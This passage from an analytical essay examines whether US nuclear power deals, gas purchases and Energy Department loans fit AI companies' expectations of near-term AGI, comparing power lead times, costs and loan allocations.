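OpenAI has made similar purchases. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in January 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during Trump's term. That October, OpenAI and Oracle placed the largest order to date for on-site gas generation, a 2.3 GW plant in Texas. In August 2026 OpenAI joined the Energy Department, Nvidia and SoftBank's SB Energy in a data-center project at a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio, which should take six years to build (Shillcock 2026, *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site*). The plan now includes about 10 GW of data centers and 10.2 GW of gas plants (Howland 2026,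 *PJM plans to study SoftBank's Ohio AI project under state agreement approach*). Some of that gas power will therefore probably not arrive until around 2032, when Meta hopes to get its first electricity from TerraPower.

Altman also backed nuclear power. Until April 2025 he chaired Oklo, which plans its own 1.2 GW of reactors in Pike County. Evidently he either saw no conflict between expecting AGI soon and backing reactors that are slow to build, or did not mind the conflict.

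### What they asked the government for

The most detailed request from an AI developer is Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025). The company expected the United States to need at least 50 GW for AI by 2028. Between 20 and 25 GW of this would go to training the most advanced models at a few sites, and a single training run would use 2 GW in 2027 and 5 GW in 2028. A gigawatt-scale data center takes up to two years to build, so Anthropic calculated that developers would need permits by 2026.

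Anthropic asked for federal land, faster grid connections, quicker permits, new power lines, and loans to increase American production of turbines and grid equipment. Its list of proposals mentions nuclear power only in the request for quicker permits, and the company did not assign nuclear a share of the 50 GW. The Palisades and Crane restarts would supply about 3 percent of the 50 GW if they open on time.

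OpenAI asked for even more. In October 2025 it urged the White House to aim for 100 GW of new energy capacity a year from all sources. The two restarts would be less than 1 percent of the 200 GW added over two years at that rate.

Neither request depended on a new reactor before 2028, as one would expect from companies with short timelines, or from anyone who knows how long reactors take to build. Anthropic has continued to worry about electricity. According to Liu, the prospectus for its stock market listing names access to power as a major business risk.

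### What the nuclear deals buy

The large technology companies have signed most of the nuclear deals. Of the 13 GW these companies had announced by June 2026, Pendleton and Schuessler attribute 6.9 GW to contracts with utilities and 6.1 GW to partnerships with companies developing new reactors.

| Buyer | Source of the power | Size | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Vistra plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania | 2.6 GW | Running now, except 433 MW of uprates |
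| Amazon | Susquehanna, Pennsylvania | 1.9 GW | Running now, full deliveries by 2032 |
| Meta | Clinton, Illinois | 1.1 GW | Running now |
| Microsoft | Crane restart, Pennsylvania | 835 MW | 2027 |
| Google | Kairos Hermes 2, Tennessee | 50 MW | 2030 |
| Meta | TerraPower | Up to 2.8 GW | 2032 to 2035 |
| Google | Three sites prepared by Elementl | 1.8 GW | 2035 |
| Meta | Oklo, Ohio | 1.2 GW | 2034 |
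| Amazon | X-energy, Washington | 320 MW at first | 2030s |

The first five rows come to about 6.5 GW, slightly less than the paper's total for utility contracts. Existing reactors supply 5.2 GW of that, so only about 1.3 GW would be new to the grid. Clinton complicates this a little, because its owner had planned to close it in 2027 and decided to keep it open because of Meta's contract. But Meta is buying credits that let it count the plant's clean power toward its climate target, not electricity for its data centers. Clinton's electricity still goes to the regional market.

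When Amazon buys 1.9 GW from a running reactor, other customers have to get that much power elsewhere. Such contracts secure power for the buyer but add none to the country's supply. That may be all a company wants if it expects AGI soon and has to secure power before its rivals do.

The last four rows involve new power, but the companies have committed little to it. Amazon helped X-energy raise $700 million, some of it from other investors. The whole amount is about a thousandth of the $700 billion that the largest cloud companies expected to spend on data centers in 2026. A company can spend that much for a chance of getting power in 2034 without a strong opinion about what the world will look like by then.

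The nuclear deals also don't seem to be a sign that companies doubt AGI. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight", and his company, Meta, then signed up for about 4 GW of new reactors, more than any other buyer. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has mocked companies that declare they have reached AGI, and Microsoft has no agreement with a developer of small reactors. If nuclear deals reflected doubt about AGI, we would expect the opposite pattern. Four companies are too few to establish a trend, but their deals give little reason to infer such doubt.

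Purchases of fast power are also weak evidence about timelines, because ordinary business reasons explain them. Pandey and colleagues estimate that an AI cloud earns $10 to 12 billion a year per gigawatt. Small gas turbines cost up to about $2,000 per kilowatt, and one Texas campus is installing 64 percent more generating capacity than its computers need, to cover cooling and breakdowns. At that ratio and price, the generators would cost about $3.3 billion per gigawatt of computers, or four months' revenue. Any company with paying customers would pay that to open a year earlier. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, puts the lost revenue much higher, at about $10 billion for every three months of delay.

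### How long the alternatives take

Gas power is faster to get than nuclear power, but by late 2026 it was no longer fast. The table shows how long a buyer waits for each source, based mostly on what Pandey and colleagues found at the end of 2025.

| Source | Wait for the equipment | Time to install |
|---|---|---|
| Rented truck-mounted turbines and engines | Short, if any are free | Weeks |
| Turbines derived from jet engines, 30 to 60 MW | 18 to 36 months | 2 to 4 weeks |
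| Industrial gas turbines, 5 to 50 MW | 12 to 36 months, less if used | Weeks |
| Gas engines | 15 to 24 months | Up to 10 months for the larger ones |
| Fuel cells | Depends mainly on Bloom's output | Weeks |
| Large gas plant | More than five years is common | About two years |
| Solar with batteries | Months, but five years or more for high-voltage transformers | Varies with size |

These times leave out permits, and an air pollution permit for on-site generators can take a year or more, even in Texas. Fuel cells avoid much of that delay because they don't burn the gas, but they cost $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt, and Bloom hoped to make only 2 GW of them a year by the end of 2026.

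The figure of a five-year wait for large turbines comes from *AI is going to run out of power* by Horton (2026), who previously worked on energy policy for the British government. At the end of 2025, Pandey and colleagues found that the three main manufacturers were taking orders for 2028 and 2029. The manufacturers have been slow to expand. GE Vernova promised 24 GW a year, which only matches its output a decade earlier. It shipped more than 60 GW in 2001, before the dot-com crash wiped out its orders. Pandey and colleagues joke that few of these manufacturers look "AGI-pilled". The manufacturers would lose more than forecasters if the forecast of endless demand proved wrong, and they have declined to expand their factories on the assumption that it is right.

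A company that ordered a large gas plant today and waited five years for its turbines would get power around the end of 2033. A utility that decided today to build an AP1000 and met the optimistic eight-year schedule would get power about a year later. The typical AP1000 schedule is still several years slower. But the National Center for Energy Analytics expected gas within two to five years and new reactors within five to ten, and those ranges now overlap more than they did.

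For somebody who expects AGI by the end of 2027, almost every option in the table would come too late. A small turbine ordered in December 2026 with a two-year wait arrives in December 2028. Liu reports that Audun Martinsen, an analyst at the consultancy Rystad Energy, says even converted jet engines take two years to get a data center running. That leaves rented equipment, used turbines, some fuel cells, and whatever companies ordered in 2024 and 2025.

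Solar panels and batteries are quick to make, and supporters of off-grid solar argue that data centers could build their own networks with them. Horton agrees for sites of about 100 MW but not for gigawatt sites, because any large network needs made-to-order transformers, which change the voltage. This is a good objection to the claim that solar could power the largest campuses within two years. But gas and nuclear power need the same transformers, so it is not a reason to prefer them.

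Connecting a new power plant to the grid takes a median of about five years from application to operation, according to *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026), which reports on a Goldman Sachs study. In 2005 the median was under 20 months, according to *Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026).

### Is power really the bottleneck?

In December 2025 four researchers at Epoch AI argued that power is less of a bottleneck for AI in America than people think. The prices above support their argument. If generators cost a developer a few months' revenue, it can pay for the expensive, inefficient kinds that other customers avoid.

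The grid also has spare capacity. The country builds enough power plants to meet demand on the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings, and many of them stand idle the rest of the time. A Council on Foreign Relations article cites a Duke University estimate that about 100 GW of new demand could connect soon without any new power plants or lines, if the new customers cut their use during the few hours a year when the grid is under most strain. That is twice the 50 GW that Anthropic expected AI to need by 2028. A data center could cut its use by running its own generators or pausing some of its work.

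Many people in the industry disagree. Goldman's Jason Tofsky called power "probably the forever bottleneck". SemiAnalysis describes utilities that promise 500 MW for 2027 and later delay delivery to 2029 because they can't get transformers and high-voltage breakers sooner. According to Liu, Morgan Stanley expects US data centers to need 97 GW by 2028 and to fall 70 GW short. On-site gas, fuel cells and nuclear projects would reduce the gap to 33 GW.

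Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a bottleneck. In the Morgan Stanley forecast, about a third of expected demand would still lack power in 2028, so those data centers would open late or somewhere else. That is a serious problem for their owners, but it does not mean AI development stops, because a developer short of power will put its best chips in the sites that have it. Local politics also causes many delays. Goldman linked local opposition to 76 of the 86 projects that developers had canceled or significantly delayed since January 2026. More generators would not have saved most of those 76, and noisy ones might have made the opposition worse.

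Epoch AI's view seems more accurate for the two or three leading developers, and the banks' view for the industry as a whole. AGI by 2027 would depend mainly on the leading developers, so a power shortage is unlikely to determine whether that forecast comes true. If so, the government's effort on reactors could not have hurt the country's chances much in an early race.

### Where the federal loans went

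If a shortage of power does hold AI back, the nuclear push could have done harm by using up money that would have bought power sooner. The Energy Department's loan office, now called the Office of Energy Dominance Financing, is the place to check for this, because it lends to both nuclear and quicker projects. It can lend more than $250 billion, according to the department's *Energy Dominance Financing Office Celebrates One Year* (2026).

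| Loan | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Company, February 2026 | $26.5 billion | 5 GW of new gas, nuclear upgrades and license renewals, batteries, hydropower, 1,300 miles of grid work |
| Ten large reactors, June 2026 (conditional) | $17.5 billion | Parts that take years to make |
| Constellation, October 2026 (conditional) | Up to $5 billion | Nearly 1.1 GW of uprates, and modernization |
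| Vistra, October 2026 (conditional) | Up to $4.2 billion | 433 MW of uprates, and keeping about 4 GW running |
| Texas grid, July 2026 | $3.26 billion | About 100 transmission projects |
| American Electric Power | $1.6 billion | Rebuilding about 5,000 miles of power lines |
| DTE Gas, Michigan | $1.6 billion | Gas pipes for local customers |
| Palisades restart | Up to $1.52 billion | 800 MW |
| Crane restart | $1 billion | 835 MW |

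The three largest nuclear loans are conditional commitments, which are promises to lend once the borrower meets certain terms, so no money has moved yet. Patteson (2026), in *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid*, describes the Texas loan as a response to demand from data centers. ABC News' *Trump administration announces $17.5 billion in loans* (2026) describes the loan for ten large reactors the same way.

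The Southern loan will finance about sixteen times as much new gas capacity as new nuclear capacity. The Department of Energy expects the nuclear uprates to add only a little over 300 MW. E&E News reports that the loan will finance 6 GW of uprates, but that is the total capacity of the existing plants that Southern will upgrade or relicense. The new gas will not all come quickly either. Georgia's regulators approved up to 6 GW of new gas plants in December 2025, to open by 2031, and Southern can draw on the loan until September 2033, according to Power Magazine.

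The loans in the table total about $62 billion. About $29 billion of that is for nuclear power alone, mostly the $17.5 billion loan for large reactors. The department says this loan could bring the ten reactors forward by up to three years. On the typical schedule that means the mid-2030s, so anyone with a short AGI timeline would rank this loan last.

The same person should rank the two restarts near the top. The department is helping to add 1.6 GW for about $2.5 billion, possibly by the end of 2027. The uprates fall in between. The department calls adding capacity at existing reactors "the fastest way to get new, reliable power online", but some of the new capacity at Constellation's Maryland plant will not arrive until 2030 or later.

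The nuclear loans probably did not crowd out loans for power projects that could be finished sooner. The loans in the table total about a quarter of what the office can lend, so it could have approved the $17.5 billion for reactors and several times as much for gas plants and power lines. Borrowers also have to repay the loans, so the cost to taxpayers is mainly the risk of default.

### Different money and different people

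Defenders of the nuclear program can go further and say that it hardly competes with fast power. The NRC reviews only nuclear projects, so its engineers would not be approving gas turbines if Trump had never signed the orders. It also charges most of its costs to the companies it regulates. State agencies issue most of the permits for gas plants, and grid operators such as PJM study the connections. The physicists at the Idaho laboratory who helped start the test reactors do not know how to shorten the queue for transformers. Private companies that never needed a federal loan are paying for most of the fast power.

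Developers planned to add 43.4 GW of solar power, 24 GW of batteries and 6.3 GW of gas in 2026, according to federal figures in Pendleton and Schuessler's paper. They say that one year of solar could be more than three times the 13 GW of nuclear deals. That comparison favors solar, because reactors run about 90 percent of the time, while solar panels produce about a quarter of their full output on average. The solar farms planned for 2026 would supply roughly 95 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and all the nuclear deals about 102. But developers planned to build the solar farms in one year, and the nuclear deals will take until about 2035.

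The two programs do share some funding. In July 2025 Japan promised to invest in the United States as part of a trade deal. The government expects that money to cover part of an $80 billion plan to build Westinghouse reactors. The money will also pay for the gas plant in Pike County. Marcellus Drilling News' *Trump Announces Largest-Ever U.S. Gas-Fired Plant Coming to Ohio* (2026) put the plant at $33 billion and 9.2 GW in February, and the whole pledge at $550 billion. Even if Japan paid for every Westinghouse reactor, the reactors and the gas plant together would use about a fifth of the pledge. The gas plant was also among the first projects that Trump announced.

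Officials' attention is harder to measure, but they have promoted both gas and nuclear. Assistant Energy Secretary Tim Walsh visited Cincinnati in mid-October 2026 to promote the Pike County gas plant and data center (Steffen 2026, *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*). Less than two weeks later, Wright was touring nuclear plants in Illinois and Michigan.

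New reactors may start competing with data centers and gas plants for workers and equipment around 2030. Ten large reactors under construction would need thousands of electricians and welders, as well as high-voltage transformers. Anthropic warned in 2025 that electricians were in short supply. Anyone who expects AGI in 2027 can ignore this problem, but it matters for the growth in electricity demand that might follow.

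The loss of federal support for solar and wind is the best evidence that policy has slowed power that can be built quickly. According to E&E News, the Energy Department canceled billions of dollars in financing that the Biden administration had offered to renewable projects, and rewrote loans to utilities to remove what it calls intermittent sources. Gregory Beard, who directs the department's loan office, defended the change by praising "baseload" power, which runs around the clock, and mentioned the nuclear revival in the same sentence. The nuclear program and the cuts to renewables therefore share a justification, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. Trump halted new leases for offshore wind on his first day back in office, four months before he signed the nuclear orders, and would very likely have cut support for renewables without them. Despite the cuts, the solar industry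 planned a record year.

The better criticism is that none of the loans in the table goes to manufacturers of turbines and grid equipment, which Anthropic had asked the government to lend to. Their backlogs now delay almost every kind of power plant, but they hesitate to expand because they remember the last bust. A federal loan could take over some of that risk, and the $17.5 billion for reactor parts applies the same idea to nuclear power. Hitachi Energy's planned transformer factory in Mississippi will cost $528 million, according to Horton, or about 3 percent of that loan. With most of its $250 billion unused, the loan office could have paid for both.
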